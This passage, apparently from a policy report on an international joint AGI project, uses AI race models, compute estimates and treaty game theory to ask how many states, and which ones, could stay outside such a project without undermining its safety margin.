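4. The holdout therefore gains by undercutting the project unless s − D is at most s(1 − e). Rearranged, this means that s is at most D/e.
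5. The project wants s to be as high as possible, because a safer AI is worth more to it. The highest level that does not tempt the holdout is D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.6, for example, the project chooses a safety of 0.5. The holdout could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Second place is also worth 0.2 (a 0.5 chance of a payoff of 0.4), so the holdout gains nothing by overtaking.

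The holdout in this example never takes a risk. The project gives up half of its precautions only because the holdout could overtake it. A promise not to race would therefore help only if the project's members believed it.

### Lead and safety delay

The formula is easier to use if D is the lead divided by the safety delay. With a six-month lead and a two-year safety delay, D is 0.25. If e = 1, the holdout would skip every precaution to win, so the project can spend only its six-month lead on safety. It does a quarter of the safety work and has a 25 per cent chance of a safe AGI. If the safety delay is ten years, the same lead covers a twentieth of the work and the chance falls to 5 per cent.

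The table gives the chance of a safe AGI for other leads, still with e = 1:

| Project's lead | Safety delay of 6 months | Safety delay of 2 years | Safety delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 year | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 years | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| No rival | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The harder alignment is, the more the project benefits from having no rival and the less any given lead protects it. Six more months of lead add 25 percentage points to the chance of success if alignment requires a two-year delay, but only 5 if it requires a ten-year delay. Having no rival at all helps most in the ten-year case.

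The length of its lead matters for a leading coalition such as Intelsat for AGI. If the American lead is now about seven months, larger training runs that add one or two years to it would raise the chance of a safe AGI. The chance would rise from 29 per cent to between 79 and 100 per cent if safety work takes two years, and from 6 per cent to between 16 and 26 per cent if it takes ten.

These percentages assume that each month of safety work helps as much as the last. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different curve, on which the chance of alignment rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, without quite reaching certainty. If two years of work give a 95 per cent chance of success on this curve, six months give about 53 per cent, rather than 25. If it takes ten years to reach 95 per cent, six months give 14 per cent. The project does better than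 in the table, but a long safety delay still leaves it with poor odds. It would do worse if the most important faults were the last ones researchers found.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a number µ. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The following chances of disaster come from their formulas, with µ = 2 and e = 1:

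| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race generally becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has little reason to try. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, which happens more often than a weak team winning. However, if teams mind losing less and capability matters little, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge.

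In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams usually increases the danger. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams, which take the most risks, become even less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. A joint project of all capable states would merge the teams and reduce enmity, but one that left out a frontier state would keep the most dangerous pair of competitors as separate teams.

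*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the earlier model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In its model, a weaker state can win by luck, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage counts. A state whose score is 0.25 higher wins 73 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 4, and more than 99 per cent of the time when it is 20.

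Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more surely rewarded. In this version of the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive. A project that published honest figures about its progress could therefore calm a distant holdout but might alarm a close one. If an intelligence explosion makes even a small lead conclusive, the race to AGI is highly decisive and the second effect outweighs the first.

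In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, as in the earlier one, only the winner can cause a disaster. They then let the loser affect safety as well, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows. Safety is then partly a public good, and each state leaves some of it to the other. This version is closer to what a joint project faces, since a holdout that finishes second may still build an AGI that no one outside that state has tested.

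### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides agree on how dangerous a rushed AGI would be, but real developers disagree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A government that considers the risk small will cut corners sooner than the formula predicts. Armstrong and colleagues also set aside values of e above 1, which would describe a state that prefers disaster to its rival's victory.

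Each side also chooses only once, whereas in practice a project and a holdout would watch each other for years, change speed and perhaps negotiate. The project's lead is fixed too, although in reality the holdout could shorten it by stealing or copying.

Finally, the model covers only the period until the first AI works. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a catastrophe could come long after that, through misuse, war or a later system that turns out to be misaligned. A project with a safe AGI would still need time to deal with these dangers, and a holdout would limit that time too.

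### Whether the holdout is racing

The doubts about China's intentions affect the estimate of e, which is how much a state minds losing the race relative to a disaster. A state that is content to follow, and wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals, would not much mind losing. If it minded losing a quarter as much as a disaster, e would be 0.25, and a six-month lead would be enough to allow a two-year safety delay.

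Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several signs that there was no race to AGI in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and many strong models had open weights. For China they rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that the country is racing because of its public rhetoric and evidence about investment. These signs are useful partly because they could change. If Beijing moved its best researchers and chips into one closed programme and stopped releasing weights, the members of a joint project would have good reason to raise their estimate of e.

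The evidence is limited because a government could hide a programme, and because open weights suit both a follower that wants to weaken the leader's business and a state that is not competing at all. If the holdout is the United States, its leaders' talk of winning suggests a much higher e.

A state's concern about losing the race also depends on what the winner could do. Supporters of a race often assume that the first AGI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that this would require a very large lead, so a state six months behind might still be able to defend itself. A holdout that believed this would have less reason to take large risks to overtake the project.

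The project's members have to act on their own estimate, however, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay while the scientists did more calculations and tests. The others showed that this was improbable, but some of them worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the US put speed first partly because Washington did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

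### Whether the project has to respond

A project with a racing holdout behind it could still refuse to race. Whether that would be sensible depends on what its members stand to lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and then correct them. The numbers show only which outcomes are better than others:

| Outcome for one state | As supporters of racing see it | As corrected in *Against racing to AGI* |
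|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the corrected version, a state gains nothing by racing alone, because a decisive advantage is harder to win than supporters think. But if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, those two scores could be reversed.

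When a state outside it is openly racing, a joint project is closer to this case than they expected any state to be. The project's members would want to know whether stopping would prevent the disaster or only let someone else cause it.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out the payoffs for the first developer to deploy AGI and for a follower. The leader gets most of the prize but pays the development cost, and both suffer the damage if the AI is misaligned. Because the damage is the same for both, it does not affect a developer's choice between leading and following. If the cost is 1, the follower's share of the prize is a fifth, the chance of alignment is one half and the damage is 100, a developer prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 3.3. Deploying AGI, however, has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 127.5. Between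 these two figures, each developer expects a loss from deploying AGI but still prefers leading to following.

This result requires the follower to face the same damage as the leader. If the rival would otherwise have deployed a safer system, or deployed it years later, the damage no longer cancels out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses for safety loses security while its rival continues. This formula leaves out catastrophe. It may well describe how governments think, but it does not show that they should think that way.

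*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is danger only when the most capable AI is further along than safety research. The danger is a disaster that would end both developers' profits, and its risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

In the pattern of behaviour called pacing, the developer behind always races. The one in front races to a chosen distance beyond the safety research, then pauses until either the safety research or its rival catches up. Once the two developers are level, both pause if they are not too far beyond the safety research. A joint project could do the same, but pausing would still carry risk, because a system that is already too capable remains dangerous while everyone waits.

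Whether pacing lasts depends on how likely racing is to cause a disaster. If the risk is low, both developers race. If it is high, racing is not stable, because each developer gains by slowing down. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, and each developer's behaviour depends on what it expects from the other. As a rough guide, suppose that racing makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year and that safety research advances at half the top speed of development. Pacing then lowers annual profit growth by 10 percentage points, and two evenly matched developers are better off pacing together if racing would bring a risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year.

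Fudenberg and Koh's results therefore favour pacing if difficult alignment means that a rushed AGI is more likely to cause a disaster, but racing if it means that safety research is slow. In the earlier model, hard alignment only made things worse, because the holdout could not respond to the danger by slowing down. A holdout that understands the risk is thus less of a problem than one whose programme is slower but whose government considers alignment easy.

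Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their main results assume that each side can see the other's progress. When they let developers hide new capabilities for a fixed time, pacing became harder to sustain, because a developer could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. An outside state that refuses inspections could hide its progress in the same way, and so could a secretive joint project.

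### How the project can speed up its rival

A joint project can shorten its own lead by frightening a state that stays outside into racing. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre attributes a classic arms race to the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Members who pool their chips to gain time for safety may look from outside like an alliance preparing to dominate the world. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the general point that what one state considers reasonable hedging can seem like aggression to another.

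The holdout can also catch up without doing the original work. Fast following can take several forms:

- It can steal the model weights. Security specialists grade protection from level 1 to level 5, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced state attackers. In 2025, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3.
- It can learn from published methods. A single paper can save a competitor months of failed experiments, even if it contains no code.
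- It can copy a model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. The holdout sends the project's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This needs only ordinary paid access.

A rival that stole the project's weights could cut a two-year lead to the few weeks or months it needs to run the model, if it has enough chips and skilled staff. Distillation helps a rival less, because it passes on only part of what a model can do, and only after the project has released the model or sold access to it. A project that kept its most capable systems internal would lose little through distillation, but it would also have less to sell or share with poorer states.

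*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that secrecy also makes public debate about the risks harder. Armstrong and colleagues write that it can prevent the trust teams would need to reach an agreement. The members could publish their safety methods and keep the rest secret, but some of those methods, such as better ways to train a model to follow instructions, also make the model more useful.

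Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects for a single project led by the United States. Like MacAskill, it predicts that a larger lead would reduce racing, and combining all Western compute might provide such a lead.

Forethought then lists reasons why the lead over China might not grow. China might centralise its own programme, perhaps faster than the West, or blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. Bureaucracy could slow the project, and its leaders might not pause even with a longer lead, because they aim to beat China. Forethought's best guess is that racing with China would intensify, but it stresses that it is very uncertain and that China might lack the compute to respond.

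An allied project might alarm China less, as Belfield expects, but any project that relies on speed for safety faces the objection that the holdout may speed up too. If both go twice as fast, the holdout does the same catch-up work in half the time. This halves the project's lead in months, while safety research that depends on human deliberation goes no faster.

A longer lead can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that may use a technology before they know how to control it, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard waits to deploy it until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the opposite case, in which enmity is high and a larger gap brings more risk. A desperate laggard may deploy whatever it has. The project's members would therefore need to reassure a holdout while pulling away from it, which is hard.

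### What players did in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and usual outcomes of "Intelligence Rising", a tabletop exercise about a race to advanced AI. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams played two states, normally the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, a team chose at most two policy actions and divided its researchers among projects without knowing what the others had chosen, and it could keep its own choices secret. At the end, a dice roll helped decide whether the most advanced AI was safe.

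Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all games. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so a lead rarely lasted. States often started negotiating near the end, under time pressure, and seldom found terms that satisfied both sides. When they did sign a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed. In some games, American companies pulled well ahead while both governments stood back, and China responded with violence. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early and built trust over years.

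These games record what informed people thought plausible in those years and are not a forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had written notes for only 17 of the 43 games, and the three facilitators also designed the game and co-authored the study. Most groups included people who already worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. Some results also followed from the rules, which let companies race ahead unless governments acted first, so it isn't surprising that governments were usually late.

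Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried about a direct war over AI and more willing to accept that China might win, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. In the race model, such an agreement would lower e, because losing would no longer mean falling under the winner's control.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's risk-taking could lead to another's. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not by itself explain the results.

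In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lagging team accepts second place once overtaking is no longer worth the danger. The participants' behaviour doesn't refute the model, since they had different payoffs, and they also risked far less than a government would. But if governments that fall behind react as the participants did, and a project spends its whole lead on safety, the holdout could use that time to take more risks than the formula allows for.

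## How many holdouts, and which ones, could be tolerated

In the race model, how careful a joint project can be without being overtaken depends on its lead over the strongest outsider, so the number of members is a poor guide to its safety. If 190 states joined but the United States did not, the project would face a rival with far more computing power than its members have. If only the United States and China joined, none of the roughly 190 states outside could compete with the project for some years. Weaker outsiders matter less, but they can help the strongest one.

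### Four kinds of outsider

A holdout's effect on the project depends mainly on whether that state has a leading AI laboratory, many advanced chips or control over part of the chip supply.

| Kind of outsider | What it has | Example | What it can do to a joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier state | A leading laboratory and many chips | The United States or China | Compete with it |
| Supplier | Part of the chip supply, but no leading laboratory | The Netherlands | Equip a competitor, or refuse to equip the project |
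| Chip-rich state | Many chips, but no leading laboratory | A Gulf state with large data centres | Rent chips to a competitor, or attract researchers and become one |
| Potential host | None of these | A small state with spare land and electricity | Let others build data centres or move chips through its territory |

Only a frontier state can compete with the project by itself, and of the two, the United States would be the more damaging holdout. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter, while Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent. A project without the United States would therefore start far behind, whereas one without China would start with a lead that it could use to take more time on safety.

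A supplier state that stays out is dangerous mostly when a frontier state stays out too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty for a halt, describes how few companies make the essential parts. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to etch the smallest transistors. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and two Korean companies and one American company dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China is trying to copy each step, but slowly. If the Netherlands and China both refused to join, ASML could sell China the machines it lacks, and the project's lead might shrink within a few years. If China were a member, the Netherlands would have no sizable competitor to help, but it could still refuse to sell to the project, and the members would have no other source.

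*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) lists what money doesn't buy quickly: power and cooling systems that take years to build, scarce research staff, and good training data. A chip-rich state with large data centres already has the power and cooling but lacks the researchers. According to the MIRI team, relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so even a few who moved to such a state would add a lot to its programme. A state that obtained a stolen model would need chips to run it but far fewer researchers.

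Few states have many AI chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which covers data centres operating in 2024 and planned up to 2030, finds 81 per cent of AI-oriented capacity in three countries and 93 per cent in ten. A project that included those ten would leave out 7 per cent, or about 1.4 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents if chips are distributed like electrical capacity. These chips would be no threat spread over more than a hundred countries, but one competitor could rent many of them.

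A potential host outside the project matters for the same reason. Like the member hosts described earlier, it can let outsiders work on its territory, and it has not promised to refuse. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese users remotely rent about a million H100-equivalents of compute, with projects in Southeast Asia as the largest part. It puts smuggled chips at about 450,000. Together, these are about half of the compute it counts for China.

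The route of the smuggled chips is visible in trade statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also identified trade networks in Southeast Asia as a likely route for restricted Nvidia chips. Malaysia has no frontier laboratory, but what happens on its territory affects how fast China's laboratories can work.

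The MIRI team warns that a member could secretly move forbidden research to a state outside the agreement, where inspectors have no right to look. Each such state therefore gives members another reason to distrust one another.

### How much compute a holdout needs

Whether an outsider could compete depends first on how long its chips would take to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI, an American company, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. Suppose that a holdout wants to repeat a run of this size, and that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed. The time needed is the number of operations divided by the combined speed of the chips:

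- Abecassis and colleagues counted 231,000 H100-equivalents in China in October 2025. Together these do 9.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 5.4 million seconds, or about 63 days.
- A holdout with 1,000 chips does 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The run takes 1.25 billion seconds, or about 40 years.

The assumed speed is conservative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, bases its calculations on lower-precision arithmetic, at which an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, the 63 days would fall to 25, and the 40 years to 16.

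The count of 231,000 chips is also too low, because it covers only large clusters that Epoch AI could identify. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter, gives 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, up from about 244,000 at the start of 2024. This agrees with the share of just over 5 per cent in Epoch AI's explorer, which leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is 2.8 million, and its author is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

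| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Time for the run with every chip | Time with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters in China that Epoch AI could identify | 231,000 | 63 days | 21 months |
| All chips that Chinese companies own legally | 1.16 million | 12 days | 4 months |
| Owned and smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 8 days | 11 weeks |
| Owned, smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 5 days | 7 weeks |

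The last column is more realistic, because nobody uses every chip in a country for one training run. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and running its products. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s that year, more than all Chinese companies together owned legally.

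Counting chips may also overstate how useful Chinese compute is. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and buggy, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for some years. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. That doubt is weaker if the whole run takes place inside one foreign data centre. But even if only a third of the 1.16 million chips were fit for training, a tenth of those could finish the run in about a year.

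China's share of the world's compute is nevertheless falling. Its companies' stock of compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. A project that held most of the world's chips could therefore train models that exceed China's in size by a growing margin. But no published estimate puts China's stock low enough for the project to treat it as harmless.

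### How long a small holdout stays harmless

The 40 years that a holdout with 1,000 chips would need is an estimate for today's methods. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 required only about 1,000 in 2024. The table shows how long a holdout would need to train a model as capable as one from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations today, if its stock stayed the same and its developers knew the new methods:

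| Chips | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 4.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 5 months | 18 days |
| 79,000 (the G7 without the United States, October 2025) | 6 months | 20 days | 2 days |
| 231,000 | 63 days | 7 days | Less than a day |

A holdout with 1,000 chips is harmless now, but on this trend, by 2030 it could train a model of that class in six months, so the project could tolerate it for only a few years. A state with 10,000 chips would reach the same point about two years earlier.

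The threefold estimate could be too high. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. If that means a tenfold fall, costs fell only a little more than twofold a year, and part of that fall came from cheaper chips. At a twofold yearly rate, a holdout with 1,000 chips would still need two and a half years for the training run after four years of progress, and it would take more than six years of progress to shorten the run to six months.

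The assumed rate of improvement could also be too low. Improvement can come in jumps. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Better methods may also come faster if AI systems begin to do most AI research. According to Scher and Thiergart, a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. After four years, a holdout that replaced its 1,000 chips on a constant budget would need only about two months for the run.

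The MIRI team points out that chips break down and become obsolete, so a state that cannot buy new ones will have fewer each year. If half of a stock of 1,000 failed every two years, 250 would be left after four years, and the run would take about two years instead of six months. This would give the project a little more time, but improvements in methods would still outpace the loss of chips.

Nobody knows whether a training run of this size would be dangerous. Grok 4 is not a superintelligence, and the dangerous size may be much larger. If it is ten times larger, the project has about two more years before a given holdout can reach it, assuming a threefold improvement each year. If it is a hundred times larger, the project has about four more years.

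The members would also have to find the small holdouts' chips. According to MIRI's draft treaty, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. It is unclear how easy it is to find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train one model across many separate sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could then replace one site with 100,000, perhaps at a somewhat higher cost. If 20 states each hosted one such site, a competitor could use them together, although no single state would look like a threat.

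How soon small holdouts matter also depends on what the project fears. If it fears being overtaken, it can ignore them for a long time, because the developer with the most compute can use the same methods as the holdouts to build a still better model. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. A holdout with 1,000 chips would fall further behind the project. But if the project fears that a careless developer could cause a catastrophe with a model above a fixed level of capability, the holdout would come closer to that level every year, whatever the project did.

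### What each further holdout adds

Suppose that each possible outsider has a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the project cares only about the strongest. The chance that all of n outsiders are weaker than some value x is xⁿ. From this it follows that the strongest of them has an average strength of n/(n + 1):

| Number of holdouts | Average strength of the strongest | Increase from the last holdout |
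|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The first holdout does as much harm as all later ones together could, because the average never quite reaches 1. Once one capable state has stayed out, another holdout therefore does less harm. Likewise, bringing in one of several equally capable holdouts helps little, because the others remain.

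AI chips are spread unevenly among states. In the October 2025 count, China had about three times as many as the six G7 members other than the United States combined. If China stays out, one of those six staying out too would not make the strongest outsider stronger. If China joins, any one of the six that stays out would have well under a tenth as many chips as the project's members. The project can therefore lose several middle powers without facing a much stronger rival, provided they act separately.

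If holdouts pool their resources, the project has to count their total strength, not only that of the strongest. With strengths between 0 and 1 as before, the total for n holdouts is on average n/2, and the tenth adds as much on average as the first. The middle-power project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would be such a pool. The 79,000 chips of the six G7 states could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about six months, even without the new data centres that the EU plans.

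The number of holdouts also matters if the main fear is an accident. Suppose each state with its own AGI programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. One state brings a risk of 10 per cent, two bring 19 per cent, five 41 per cent and ten 65 per cent. The second state adds almost as much risk as the first. Only states that could build AGI count here. There are now two, but there would be more as the compute needed fell.

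The MIRI team writes that having many holdouts would also make other states less willing to join. Companies in states that joined would bear the cost of the rules, and competitors elsewhere could undercut them, so companies would lobby their governments to stay out. Members would also have to watch every state outside, which at the start would mean a few members watching many states. Small states in particular might not want to pay for this.

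### Why states stay out of agreements that would help them

Some states might stay outside a joint project even though they wanted it to succeed. The economist Scott Barrett explained why in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because no world government can force states to keep a treaty, he studied which agreements would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

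Here is a simplified example. There are ten states. Taking part costs a state 2.5, and each participant brings a gain of 1 to every state, including those that do not take part. A state that acts alone pays 2.5 for a gain of 1 and loses 1.5, so without an agreement nobody acts. If k states act together, each member gets k − 2.5 and each outsider gets k:

| Members | Payoff for each member | Payoff for each outsider |
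|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | (no outsiders) |

With three members, no state wants to leave. If one did, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. With four members, each wants to leave, because the other three would continue and the state that left would get 3 instead of 1.5. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fourth member. Three states therefore join and seven stay out, and the ten gain 22.5 in total. If all ten joined, each would be better off and the total would be 75.

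Barrett also finds that large agreements survive mainly when they achieve little. If taking part cost 8.5 instead of 2.5, nine of the ten states would join, because if any one of them left, the other eight would no longer gain by cooperating. But full cooperation would then gain the ten states only 15 in total, compared with 75 when the cost is 2.5.

The example describes fairly well the states that cannot build AGI. Portugal or New Zealand would have to pay to join a project and accept its rules, but they would benefit from a safer world either way. If they stayed out, the project would lose some money, staff and legitimacy, but it would not gain a competitor. So a project should expect many such holdouts, and it can tolerate them at least until small programmes become dangerous.

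The example does not apply to frontier states such as China or the United States. If one of them stays out, it may undo what the others have contributed to the common safety, as well as failing to contribute itself, as Portugal would.

### When no capable state can be spared

A weakest-link good is a shared benefit that exists only if every capable party does its part. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the idea in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with an island whose inhabitants each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. When a storm comes, the sea enters over the lowest dike, however high the others are. The MIRI team thinks safety from superintelligence works the same way, because one careless project outside an agreement could be enough to cancel the caution of every member.

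The incentives are then quite different from those in Barrett's example. Suppose that three of the ten states could build AGI. Taking part costs each of the three 2.5, and every state gains 10 if all three join but nothing if even one refuses. A capable state that expects the other two to join gets 7.5 by joining and 0 by staying out. It can't benefit from leaving the work to the others, because their work is useless without it. Each of the three is pivotal, meaning its decision alone can determine the result. The project can't spare any of them, but each has a stronger reason to join than any state in Barrett's example had.

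That reason depends on trust. A state that joins while another refuses loses 2.5 and gains nothing. With the numbers above, joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all the other capable states join is above 25 per cent. If there is one other such state, it must be more than 25 per cent likely to join. If there are two, each must be more than 50 per cent likely, and if there are nine, about 86 per cent. Cooperation is therefore easier now, with two frontier states, than it would be if better methods brought AGI within reach of ten.

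The agreement also depends on a shared belief about the danger. Suppose one of the three capable states thinks the danger is only a fifth as great as the others do, and so values the agreement at 2 instead of 10. It would lose 0.5 by joining even if it were certain the others would join, so it stays out. In Barrett's example, each of the others would lose 1 if one sceptical state stayed out. Here, each loses the full 10. The agreement can go no further than its least worried capable state will accept, and that state may also expect to benefit from building AGI first.

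This kind of disagreement already exists. MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and neither has agreed to one since. A government can also understate its worry, because a pivotal state that seems reluctant can ask for more in return for joining.

Some supporters of a joint project would dispute that safety is a weakest-link good. If the project built an aligned AGI well before anyone else, it could use the AGI to find software faults, design vaccines and detect dangerous programmes. Safety would then be closer to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, which the strongest single effort supplies for everyone. One asteroid defence, for example, would protect the whole planet, however many states had contributed nothing. The project could tolerate even a frontier state outside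 it, provided it stayed far enough ahead of that state.

MIRI's draft treaty says that some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that good defences may not be possible, and gives biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence is possible, it may come too late. Engineers might eventually secure every power grid and hospital network, but AI systems will probably be able to attack them before then. A leading coalition that relies on its own AGI for protection therefore needs a long enough lead to build these defences as well as align the system. If the holdout is only months behind, safety is in practice a weakest-link good, even if that changes later.

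### Minimum participation and the states that must join

A treaty can deal with the lack of trust by setting a minimum participation requirement, so that it takes effect only after a certain number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it. In the weakest-link example, a state that signed early would lose nothing if another capable state refused, because the treaty would never take effect. Signing would then be safe whatever the others did, and if all three states believed in the danger, all three would sign.

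A minimum-participation rule works only if the members would really give up when the minimum was not met. In Barrett's example, a treaty could require all ten states to join, so that any one refusal would stop it. But if one state refused, the other nine would each still gain 6.5 by going ahead, so they would be tempted to write a new treaty without it. The reluctant state knows this and can safely refuse. With a weakest-link good, the threat to give up is believable because the other states would gain nothing by going ahead without the holdout.

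A joint project lies between these cases. Its founders could require both frontier states to ratify before it begins. But if China refused, the other members would probably go ahead without it, because they would still want a share in the technology and a say over how the United States uses it. China could foresee this. The requirement would also give each named state a veto, which it could use to demand a larger share of the votes or the profits, so such a treaty should name only the states it cannot do without.

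The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives the clearest published list of the states that would most need to join, although it wrote the list for a treaty to halt AI development. The team considers the treaty viable only if both frontier states, the United States and China, are parties. It also counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players because of their place in the chip supply chain, and calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It does not require potential hosts to join at the start.

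Taiwan is a special case, because China does not recognise it as a state and would oppose its signing. The draft treaty suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A joint project could use the same method for a supplier it needs but cannot formally admit.

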